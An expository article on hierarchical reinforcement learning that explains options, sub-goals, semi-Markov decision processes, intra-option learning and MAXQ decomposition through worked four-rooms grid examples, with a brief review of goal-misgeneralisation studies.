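# How sub-goals emerge in hierarchical reinforcement learning: options and intrinsic rewards

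## Reinforcement learning and what counts as a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In its basic form, the agent chooses one small action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning also lets the agent choose among options, which are courses of action that can last many steps, such as walking to the door of a room. An option often aims at an intermediate result, called its sub-goal. Researchers have long tried to build agents that find useful sub-goals on their own. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey the large literature on this effort and find it still unclear what makes one set of options and sub-goals better than another.

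### States, rewards and values in a four-room grid

A small navigation task can introduce the vocabulary. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) used a grid of four rooms connected by narrow hallways. We can place a robot in the upper-left room and a battery charger somewhere else. The robot's state is the cell it occupies. In each state it has four primitive actions (up, down, left, right), and each lasts one time step. The floor is slippery, so a move goes in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. Each step gives a reward of 0 until the robot is on the charger, where any action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

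This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. How the robot came to be in its cell makes no difference. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

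The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and Sutton and colleagues set it at 0.9. The value of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which ties each state to the states one step away:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

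Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. For the best policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions.

If the floor does not slip, the charger cell has value 1 and the cell beside it has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because moving onto the charger gives no reward and leads to a cell with value 1. One cell further back, the value is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This matches the return from that cell, where rewards of 0, 0 and 1 add up to 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 after discounting. With slipping, a first pass of the equation (starting from zero everywhere but the charger) gives the neighbouring cell only 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, because a third of the probability leads to cells that still have value 0.

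### Why distant rewards are hard, and why researchers turned to hierarchy

Once the agent has good values, it can act well by moving towards the higher number, but learning those values is hard. Until the robot first reaches the charger, every reward it has seen is 0, so the equation gives every direction the same value. The robot can only wander, and random steps mostly cancel out. On open floor, a random walker is typically within about 20 cells of its start after 400 steps. Tasks that need one exact sequence are harder still. With four choices at each move, the chance of hitting on a particular run of ten moves is about one in a million. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in large language models. Such a model varies its output one token (a short piece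 of text) at a time, and it may make no progress if it must get many tokens right before it receives any reward.

Suppose the robot reaches the charger by chance after sixty moves. It then has to learn which of those moves deserve credit. A one-step learning rule raises the estimate only for the last move before the reward, and the estimate for the move before that doesn't rise until a later visit. Rules that update several steps at once need fewer visits, but the sequence is still sixty moves long.

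Sutton and colleagues showed the delay by planning with a known model of the grid. They put the goal in a hallway and applied the Bellman equation for the best policy to every cell, in repeated sweeps. With primitive actions, the region of accurate values grew by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most cells still had a value of zero. They then replaced the primitive actions with eight options, two per room, each of which takes the robot to one of that room's hallways. Two sweeps now gave every cell an accurate value. They acknowledged that this example was favourable because the goal lay where some of the options end. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the robot could never reach it using the hallway options alone. It could with a mixture of options and primitive actions, but value first had to spread outward cell by cell until it reached a hallway.

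Reusing stretches of behaviour goes back at least to the planning programs of the early 1970s. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended the robot planner STRIPS so that it could generalise a finished plan, save it and use it as a single "macro action" in a later plan. Strictly, a macro action is a fixed sequence of actions, and on the slippery floor above, a fixed sequence of five moves goes as intended only about 13% of the time. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of learners instead. They divided a 32-by-32 maze into quarters, and those into quarters again, and gave each region a "manager" that learned which commands to issue to the managers below it. The system started more slowly than ordinary one-step learning, because it wasted many early moves, but later learned the way to the goal much more quickly (Dayan and Hinton had done little tuning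 and advised caution about the comparison). The 1999 paper by Sutton and colleagues supplied the general framework that most later work uses. Their options follow policies, so an option can respond to a slip, whereas a fixed sequence would continue unchanged.

Options do not expand what an agent can do in principle because, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, primitive actions alone can always express an optimal policy. A badly matched set of options can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour, and finding a good set may take more experience than solving the task directly. How much options help therefore depends on which sub-goals they serve.

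### Three meanings of "goal"

Researchers use "goal" for the reward a designer writes, for the signal that trains one part of an agent, and for the outcome an observer infers from the agent's behaviour or internal activity. The word is therefore ambiguous even in the four rooms, where reaching the charger seems the obvious goal.

On the standard view, the goal is the task reward, the numerical signal that defines the designer's task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation whose meaning lies in which policies it ranks above others. The reward of 1 at the charger has no meaning by itself, since a reward of 7 there would rank every policy in the same order.

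A reward that depends only on the current state and action also cannot express every goal. Suppose the robot always passes through two hallways in turn, and the designer will accept keeping left in both or keeping right in both, but not a mixture. Ranking left-left above left-right requires a higher reward for left in the second hallway, but ranking right-right above right-left requires a higher reward for right there. No such reward can do both, although the designer can solve this case by adding a memory of the first choice to the state. Abel and Ho review a general theorem of this kind, which Abel and co-workers proved in 2021. They also restate a later result by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice and a fifth axiom about delay.

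Some parts of a hierarchical agent learn from signals other than the task reward. Under a principle Dayan and Hinton named reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, even if the command was a mistake and the larger goal fails. The sub-manager gets nothing for doing something else, even if the larger goal succeeds. Low-level learners can therefore become quite competent before the whole system has ever reached its goal. This kind of signal is a sub-goal reward; Klissarov and colleagues call it "option reward" and distinguish it from the environment's reward. An agent may also generate intrinsic reward that isn't tied to reaching a particular state, such as a reward for novelty.

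An observer can attribute a goal to an agent without knowing any of these signals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, which is the training reward, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimise. Their formal test counts an agent as goal-directed if the paths it takes are, on average, more probable under a model of reward-pursuing agents than under a model of devices that pursue no reward. If an agent passes this test in new conditions but earns little of the intended reward, they call this goal misgeneralisation.

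Researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still navigated competently to the upper right corner. Hubinger suggested this kind of test in 2019, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still uses a rebuilt version of the maze.

"It wants the corner" is too simple a description of at least one such network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five block at the upper right. In about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. The researchers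 also found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese. By raising a single activation in one of them, they could often send the mouse towards a place they chose. These results are evidence that the policy has at least two goals and that the layout of the maze helps determine which one prevails.

Behaviour can also suggest a goal that an agent may not have. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a goal square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model could have been pursuing the key, or the key could have distracted it on the way to the goal. Arghal and colleagues argue for examining internal activity as well as behaviour,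 partly because an agent that has a goal but lacks the ability to achieve it can look much like one that lacks the goal.

The four rooms can illustrate all three meanings of "goal." Suppose the charger stays in the bottom-right corner throughout training, and the robot's state includes the charger's position. The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. One of the robot's options learns from a sub-goal reward of 1 for reaching the hallway on the right of the starting room. On a successful run, the robot goes through the hallway and reaches the charger in the corner, so its path is consistent with all three goals. The designer then moves the charger into the starting room. If the robot still goes through the hallway to the far corner, the task reward stays at 0, the option receives its full sub-goal reward, and an observer would infer that the robot seeks the corner. Saying that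 the robot "has the sub-goal of reaching the hallway" then correctly describes a training signal, but doesn't specify what the designer asked for or what the robot as a whole pursues.

### Where a sub-goal can come from

The hallway is a sub-goal in that example because a designer specified it. Sutton and colleagues likewise took the sub-goals of their hallway options as given and left open where such sub-goals come from. Dayan and Hinton's maze is mostly a similar case. They divided the maze into quarters themselves, a division they called fairly arbitrary, and the system learned only which region to aim for and when.

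A designer can instead write a discovery rule that selects the sub-goals. One such rule identifies states that lie between densely connected regions, and another identifies states that the agent visits often on successful runs but not on failed ones. In the four-rooms environment, the connectivity rule should select the hallways, even though nobody listed them. The rule still reflects the designer's judgement about what makes a state useful.

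Training can also produce sub-goals that no rule specifies. Kobayashi and colleagues trained networks to predict the next actions of expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order. The data contained no rewards and no labels for the current target, yet a linear classifier could identify the target from the network's internal activity, and its confidence grew as the agent took more steps. A small linear adjustment near the middle of the network could make it head for a chosen target. By switching between adjustments in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete sequences that were longer than any in training and in new orders. However, the experts were already travelling from target to target, so the sub-goals were present in the behaviour the network learned from. The researchers also used the true labels to train both the classifier and these first adjustments.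 Another network in the study learned to generate such adjustments without labels, but it also learned from expert behaviour.

In the keys-and-chests experiment of Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned without an expert's example, and nobody specified keys as a sub-goal. It earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys earned it nothing and collecting them took extra time. This evidence is behavioural, however, and Langosco and colleagues allow that other objectives could explain what their agents do.

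"Emergence" here covers sub-goals that a discovery rule selects and sub-goals that training produces without such a rule, but not sub-goals that a designer specifies. We can check which state a discovery rule selected, because the program has to store that state to train an option towards it. When training alone produces a sub-goal, there may be no such record, and we may have to infer the sub-goal from the agent's behaviour or internal activity.

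## What an option is and how it changes the decision problem

An option has three components. The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option is running. The termination condition β gives, for each state the agent enters, the probability that the option ends there:

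$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Sutton and colleagues introduced this definition in 1999, and it is still the standard one. Deep-learning researchers often call options "skills", as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) notes.

In the four rooms, one option takes the robot from the upper-left room to the hallway on the right. The room also has a hallway at the bottom. The robot may start the option in any cell of the room or in the bottom hallway. The policy follows a shortest path to the right-hand hallway while minimizing the chance of entering the bottom one. The termination condition is 0 in every cell of the room and 1 everywhere outside it, including both hallways. If the robot slips into the bottom hallway, the option therefore ends and the robot can choose again.

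Because an option has an initiation set and a termination condition, its policy only has to cover the states where the option can run. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a hand-written controller that docks a robot with its charger. The designer can restrict the initiation set to states where the charger is in sight, and end the option when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. Many researchers simplify the definition. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), for example, drops the initiation set and lets every option start in any state.

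A primitive action is an option that lasts one step. The action "up" becomes an option if its initiation set contains every state where the robot can choose "up", its policy always selects "up", and its termination condition is 1 everywhere. In most cells of the grid, the robot can then choose among six options, four that last one step and two that lead to hallways. A policy over options, written μ, gives the probability of choosing each option. When an option ends, the robot uses μ to select the next one.

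### How an option differs from a fixed sequence of actions

A robot following the sequence "right, right, down" moves down on its third step wherever it is. A hallway option's policy selects each move based on the robot's current cell, not the step count, so it can respond when the robot slips.

A Markov option is one whose policy and termination condition depend only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues also allow semi-Markov options, which may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. This wider class includes fixed sequences of primitive actions and options with a time limit, such as "head for the hallway, but give up after 20 steps". A Markov option cannot have an exact time limit, because the current state doesn't record how many steps have passed. Klissarov and colleagues point out that ending the option with probability 1/20 at every step has a similar effect,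 since the option then lasts 20 steps on average.

### Why an MDP with options is a semi-Markov decision process

A robot that follows options makes decisions at irregular intervals. It may choose an option, walk for five time steps, then choose again and walk for eleven. An ordinary MDP doesn't allow for this, because every action takes one time step. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) lets actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent in an MDP faces an SMDP if it selects only from a fixed set of options and runs each one until it terminates.

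An SMDP requires a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The proof sketch involves checking that the decision problem with options has all of these. Its states are those of the original MDP, and its actions are the options.

To obtain these, suppose the robot starts option $o$ in cell $s$. The option's policy gives the probability of each first move, the MDP gives the probability of each resulting cell, and the termination condition gives the probability of stopping there. Repeating this calculation step by step gives the probability that the option ends in any given cell after any given number of steps, along with the reward collected on the way. Because the MDP is Markov and the option depends only on events since its own start, the reward and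 the distribution depend only on $s$ and $o$, as an SMDP requires.

The theorem would not hold if an option broke this rule. Suppose an option turned left if the robot had just been following one option and right if it had been following another. Starting it in the same cell could then lead to two different distributions of outcomes, so the cell alone would no longer be enough to predict what follows.

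The theorem also requires the options to stay fixed. If the agent is still learning an option's policy, the states where that option ends will shift, which changes the SMDP that the policy over options faces. The theorem further requires each option to run to its end, which is the designer's choice. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) contrasts this with choosing an option again at every step, and sets the mode separately for training and deployment. Klissarov and colleagues mostly avoid the SMDP description because it no longer holds once an agent can interrupt its options or blend several of them.

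When the conditions hold, researchers can apply existing SMDP planning and learning methods and convergence results. An agent may then need only a handful of decisions to follow a route of hundreds of primitive steps.

### Option models and the Bellman equation

To plan with an option, an agent has to predict what will happen if it starts the option in a given state. The option model supplies this prediction in two parts. The reward part is the expected discounted reward until termination:

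$$r^o_s = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}\big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the option takes, which may vary from one run to the next. The other part predicts where the option will end:

$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(s', k)$$

In this formula, $\Pr(s', k)$ is the probability that the option ends in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. The quantity $p^o_{ss'}$ is smaller than the total probability of ending in $s'$ because it discounts later arrivals more. If an option always reaches a hallway in 5 steps, and γ is 0.9, its entry for that hallway is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. If slips make the option take 5 steps half the time and 7 steps the other half, the entry is (0.590 + 0.478)/2 ≈ 0.534. Discounting by the average length of 6 steps would give slightly less, 0.531. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) studies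 a simpler model based on an option's expected length.

With these models, the value of a state under a policy over options obeys a Bellman equation of the familiar form:

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\Big[r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'}\, V^\mu(s')\Big]$$

The discount γ does not appear separately because the model already includes it. For the best policy over options, a maximum replaces the average over options. If every option lasts one step, the equation reduces to the ordinary one for primitive actions.

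An option can carry value to a distant state in fewer planning sweeps than primitive actions need. Suppose the goal is a hallway with value 1, all other values start at 0, and there are no rewards along the way. The robot is in a cell from which an option reaches the goal in exactly 5 steps. In a single sweep, the equation gives that cell the value 0 + 0.9⁵ × 1 ≈ 0.59. With primitive actions on a floor that doesn't slip, the first sweep changes only the cell next to the goal, which gets 0.9. The next three sweeps assign 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 to cells further back, and the robot's cell gets its value of 0.59 only in the fifth.

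The model also lets the agent compare options of different lengths. If another option takes the robot in 2 steps to a state worth 0.7, that option is worth 0.81 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57, so the longer walk to the goal is slightly better. If each step instead gave a reward of −1 and the hallway were worth 10, the 5-step option would be worth about −4.10 + 5.90 = 1.80.

A planner with correct option models always obtains the value it planned for. Sutton and colleagues contrast this guarantee with methods that simplify a problem by grouping states together. The plan is still only the best that the available options allow.

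An agent without a model can learn from experience instead. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,o)$ of the return from starting option $o$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. In SMDP Q-learning, the agent updates this estimate each time an option ends:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected during the option, $k$ is its duration, $s'$ is the state where it ended, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot takes 5 steps to reach a hallway it already values at 1. If the old estimate was 0 and α is 1/8, the new estimate is 0.59/8 ≈ 0.07. Repeated visits move it towards 0.59.

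### Planning and learning in the four rooms

When Sutton and colleagues used the eight hallway options to plan for a goal in a hallway, values spread room by room instead of cell by cell. The first of the two sweeps gave accurate values to every cell in the rooms next to the goal, and the second did the same for the remaining rooms.

Each sweep also took less computation. In a typical cell, the planner considered two hallway options with two possible end states each, rather than four primitive actions with four possible next cells each. This comparison excludes the work of obtaining the models, because the researchers gave the planner accurate models of all eight options.

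When the goal was inside a room and both hallway options and primitive actions were available, accurate values took two sweeps to reach a hallway. From the third sweep onwards, the hallway options spread these values across whole rooms, and by the fourth the values were close to correct everywhere. With primitive actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had any value by then.

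In the third sweep, the best plan found from one corner of the goal's room was to walk up to a hallway and then back down to the goal, so the corner's value was briefly based on this detour. The next sweep replaced it with a more direct route. Hallway options can therefore provide a usable plan early, which primitive actions can improve later. However, Sutton and colleagues cite a result by Hauskrecht and co-workers that adding options can slow planning if the initial values are too optimistic.

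In the learning experiments, the robot used SMDP Q-learning and was given no models. It began each episode in the upper-left corner and chose at random 10% of the time. It had either primitive actions only, hallway options only, or both. Whenever it had hallway options, it reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. It had not yet learned where the goal was, so that early benefit must have come from how it explored. A robot that picks hallway options at random crosses whole rooms instead of wandering near its start.

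When the goal was a hallway, the robots with hallway options kept their advantage throughout the experiment. When the goal was inside a room, the robot with only hallway options did worse than the others in the long run. It could reach the goal and end the episode only by landing on the goal cell on its way to a hallway, so the best it could do was move between hallways until that happened. More training could not fix this, because none of its options let it turn towards the goal when it was nearby. The robot with primitive actions started slowly but eventually learned to walk straight to the goal.

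Giving the robot both kinds of option avoids this limit, but in this experiment it reduced the advantage over primitive actions alone. Abel points out that adding options to the primitive actions also gives the agent more choices to search, which can slow learning.

### Learning about options the agent is not following

SMDP Q-learning makes little use of what happens during an option. If the robot walks five steps to a hallway, the algorithm updates only the estimate for the cell where the robot started. But if the option is Markov, the robot would have behaved the same way if it had started the option in any of the four cells in between, so the walk contains four more examples of the option that the algorithm doesn't use.

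Intra-option learning updates estimates after every step. When the robot enters a new state $s'$, an option either continues or ends. If it continues, the robot can expect $Q(s',o)$, and if it ends, the robot can choose the best option available there. The value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ running is therefore:

$$U(s',o) = \big(1-\beta(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta(s')\max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

The agent then moves its estimate for the previous state towards the reward plus the discounted value of arriving:

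$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q(s,o)\big]$$

The agent can make this update without following option $o$, as long as it took an action that $o$ would have selected. Suppose the robot is choosing single steps at random and moves right. If the option for the right-hand hallway would also have moved right from that cell, the robot can update its estimate for that option. The estimate for the bottom-hallway option stays the same if that option would have moved down. The robot can therefore use one step to update its estimates for several options, provided they would all have selected that step.

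Sutton and colleagues proved that this method converges to the correct values for Markov options with deterministic policies, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh tested it in the four rooms with a robot that chose only primitive actions, at random. The robot's estimates for all eight hallway options approached the true values, although it never selected any of them. SMDP Q-learning would have learned nothing about the options in this case.

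When the robot could select hallway options, intra-option learning reduced the errors in its option values faster than SMDP Q-learning and was the first to reach the best policy. It also beat a variant of SMDP Q-learning that updated the values of the primitive actions taken along the way. A similar method learned the option models faster than a method that waited for each option to finish. These gains depend on knowing the options' policies and termination conditions. The options must also be Markov, which excludes those whose behavior depends on when they began, as it can for an option with a time limit.

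An agent can have accurate values for an option it has never followed. The option it is following now can't be determined solely from what it has learned about its options.

### Why position alone does not determine the next move

In the upper-left room, the route between the right-hand hallway and the bottom one turns a corner. At the corner cell, a robot heading for the bottom hallway moves down, while a robot heading for the right-hand hallway moves right. Both options are Markov, and so is the policy that selected them, but the robot's next move depends on which option it is following, so it can't be predicted from the current cell alone.

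Sutton and colleagues call the step-by-step behaviour that a policy over options produces the flat policy. It is usually not Markov if any of the options last more than one step. A Markov policy with the same average behaviour in each cell would make the robot behave differently. If the two routes were equally common, such a policy would move the robot down half the time and right half the time at the corner, whatever it had been doing before, so a robot arriving from the right would turn back half the time.

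Adding the current option to the state removes the problem. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, work with pairs $(s,o)$ of a state and an option. After the agent takes action $a$, the probability of the next pair is:

$$\Pr(s',o' \mid s,o,a) = p(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,\mathbf{1}[o'=o] + \beta_o(s')\,\mu(o' \mid s')\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[o'=o]$ is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. The equation therefore covers two cases: the current option continues, or it ends and the policy over options selects the next one. The state and current option together contain everything needed to predict what the agent will do, so the process is Markov again.

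The current option is part of the agent, since changing it does not move the robot or alter the rooms. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) describe it as an "internal control state" in the agent's memory. On their account, the SMDP summarizes this process by including only what happens between one choice and the next. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) likewise treats the option as a latent variable, which an observer does not see directly. Its value depends on the current state and the previous option.

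This variable gives a precise meaning to the claim that an agent is "in the middle of" something. The agent selected an option earlier, and that option determines its behaviour until it ends. Two robots can stand in the same cell, with the same task and the same learned values, and be in the middle of different things. The claim is less informative when options last only one step, because the agent then makes a fresh choice at every step, or when the state alone determines which option is running. Abel studies a restricted class of options of the second kind, for which the flat policy is always Markov.

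Behaviour at the corner is also weaker evidence for options than it may appear. A robot without options could make the same movements by remembering which hallway it last passed through and using that memory to choose each step. The movements show that something besides the robot's position affects its choices, but whether that something is an option, as formally defined, depends on how the robot works internally.

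### What the definition leaves out

An option need not have a sub-goal, because its definition requires only an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition. For example, suppose an option can start anywhere, moves the robot in a random direction at each step, and ends with probability 0.1 after each move. It lasts ten steps on average, and an agent can learn its value and plan with it, but it brings about no particular outcome other than some wandering. The one-step option "up" has no obvious sub-goal either.

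We can't always identify an option's sub-goal from its termination condition. In the four rooms, the two hallway options in each room have the same termination condition, since both end as soon as the robot leaves the room's interior. To tell which hallway each option is for, we have to look at where its policy leads or know what the designer intended.

In Abel's example, an option starts in the corner of a room and ends at either of the room's two hallways, and its policy takes the agent to one of them as quickly as possible. We could describe its sub-goal as leaving the room or as reaching the nearest hallway. Abel defines the policy as the one that maximises a signal of 1 at those two hallways, but that signal is not part of the option. A programmer who wrote out the same moves by hand would have produced an identical option.

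Klissarov and colleagues point out that the definition does not require an option to optimise anything. They call options that do have an objective "subgoal options", and treat that objective as an additional design choice. Sutton and colleagues also add sub-goals separately, by assigning values to the states where an option may end and training the option's policy to reach those with higher values.

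## How an option comes to have a sub-goal

In the 1999 framework, a designer gives an option a sub-goal in two steps. The designer first chooses the set of states where the option must stop, written $\mathcal{G}$, and then assigns each of them a stopping value, $g(s)$, for how desirable it is to stop there. The option ends whenever it enters a state in $\mathcal{G}$ and nowhere else, so the agent only has to learn its policy. The best policy maximises

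$$V_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} + \gamma^k g(S_{t+k})\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of steps until the option stops. Every term but the last is task reward collected on the way. The last term is the stopping value, which counts for less the longer the option takes.

Each option's stopping values show which hallway it is for. For the option that leads to the right-hand hallway of the upper-left room, the stopping value is 1 in that hallway and 0 in the bottom hallway and everywhere else outside the room. The option for the bottom hallway stops in the same states, but its stopping value is 1 in the bottom hallway and 0 in the right-hand one.

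The agent can learn the policy with ordinary Q-learning. It keeps an estimate $Q_g(s,a)$ for each primitive action $a$ in each state $s$. Suppose a move earns task reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$. If the option continues in $s'$, the update is

$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a') - Q_g(s,a)\big]$$

and if $s'$ is in $\mathcal{G}$, the stopping value takes the place of the later estimates:

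$$Q_g(s,a) \leftarrow Q_g(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, g(s') - Q_g(s,a)\big]$$

If α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at zero, the robot's first step into the target hallway raises the estimate for that move to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A step into the other hallway leaves the estimate for that move at zero.

These updates work whatever the robot is trying to do, so one stream of experience can train many options. Sutton and colleagues let the robot move at random through the four rooms, with no charger and a task reward of zero everywhere. Its estimates for the hallway options still approached the correct values. The robot could therefore learn to reach the hallways before any task required it to, although the researchers had supplied the sub-goals.

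### Keeping or ignoring the task reward

Every task reward in that experiment was zero, so the experiment could not show how the task reward affects an option. Many later methods leave out the task reward and train an option to reach a sub-goal, such as a doorway, in as few steps as possible.

In this example, two routes lead to a hallway with a stopping value of 1, and γ is again 0.9. The short route takes 4 steps, and its second step crosses a puddle that carries a task-reward penalty of 0.5. The long route takes 8 steps and has no penalty.

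| Route | Discounted stopping value | Discounted task cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 4 steps | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Long, 8 steps | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

When training leaves out the puddle penalty, the short route has a higher value than the long one, 0.66 to 0.43. Including the penalty lowers the short route's value to 0.21, so the long route becomes better. This result also depends on the stopping value. With the penalty included, the routes tie at a stopping value of about 2, and at 10 the short route is better again, 6.11 to 4.30.

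Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the task reward. In their "reward-respecting" sub-tasks, the option accumulates the task reward until it stops, as in the 1999 formula. They also tie the stopping value to what the agent currently believes the state is worth for the main task:

$$z(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w} - w)\,x(s)$$

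Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the estimated value of the state, and $x(s)$ measures a chosen feature, such as being in the hallway. The weight $w$ is what that feature currently contributes to the estimate, and $\bar{w}$ is a more optimistic figure. The second term is therefore a bonus for stopping where the feature is present. Without the bonus, the sub-task would approximate the main task, and they expect that solving it would add nothing new. (They also discount the stopping value by one step fewer than the 1999 paper, whose convention the table follows. The long route wins under either.)

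The idea was tested in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway, with the start in one room and the goal in the other. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step through a patch between the start and the hallway gave a reward of −1. One option learned to reach the hallway with the task reward included and $\bar{w}$ set to 1, and it went around the patch. A second option learned only to reach the hallway or the goal in the fewest steps, and it went straight through the patch.

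The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of the primitive actions and of one option at a time. The planner worked out the value of the start state much faster with the reward-respecting option than with primitive actions alone, but more slowly with the shortest-path option. Of the two reasons they suggest for the slowdown, the more likely is that a route through the patch is rarely part of a good plan. The other is that any extra option adds a calculation to every update, but the reward-respecting option added the same calculation and planning was still faster.

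How much an option respects the task reward depends on $\bar{w}$. When the researchers raised $\bar{w}$ to 100, the option took the shortest path through the patch, and at 10 its behaviour was in between. Even at 1, in the cells of the second room closest to the hallway, the option's policy takes the robot back to the hallway, away from the goal, because the bonus makes stopping there worth more than finishing the task.

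In a larger four-room grid with a slippery floor, planning was again faster with reward-respecting options than with shortest-path ones. Planning with primitive actions alone eventually gave slightly higher estimates than any set of options, though Sutton and colleagues caution that these were estimated values and the difference may not be significant. All this evidence comes from small grids in which the researchers themselves picked the hallways.

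### Why good parts can make a poor whole

The task reward earned before an option stops is not always enough to judge the option by, because where it stops affects later reward. Dietterich (2008; journal version 2000) made this problem precise in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into sub-tasks. Each sub-task has a condition for ending, a list of the primitive actions and other sub-tasks it may use, and a "pseudo-reward" for each state where it can end. The pseudo-reward is a sub-goal reward that the agent adds to the task reward when it learns the sub-task's policy.

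In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot starts in a room with two doors and must reach a goal in the next room. Each move gives a reward of -1. The programmer defines one sub-task for leaving the first room and another for reaching the goal, and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0, so the robot learns to leave by the nearer door. But the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. From a cell that is 2 moves from the lower door and 4 from the upper, the robot takes the lower door and reaches the goal in 8 moves, although the route through the upper door takes 6.

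The robot's policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each sub-task's policy is the best one for that sub-task's own rewards, given the policies of any sub-tasks it calls. It is not hierarchically optimal, because another policy that fits the hierarchy would earn more task reward. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best possible policy, which the hierarchy may rule out. The hierarchy ruled out the best policy for the earlier robot that had only hallway options when its goal lay in the middle of a room.

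Dietterich's algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. He deliberately aimed for this weaker standard because it lets an agent solve a sub-task without knowing why the sub-task is needed. In his taxi example, fetching a passenger and delivering them both use the same sub-task for driving to a location. The best route doesn't depend on whether the passenger is in the car, so the agent can learn it once and use it for both.

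A programmer could fix the two-door example by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower, the true total rewards for finishing the task from each. This requires knowing the solution to the rest of the task. Dean and Lin proposed starting from guesses and revising them. Their method reaches hierarchical optimality, but Dietterich points out that it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving the original problem. He usually gave successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100.

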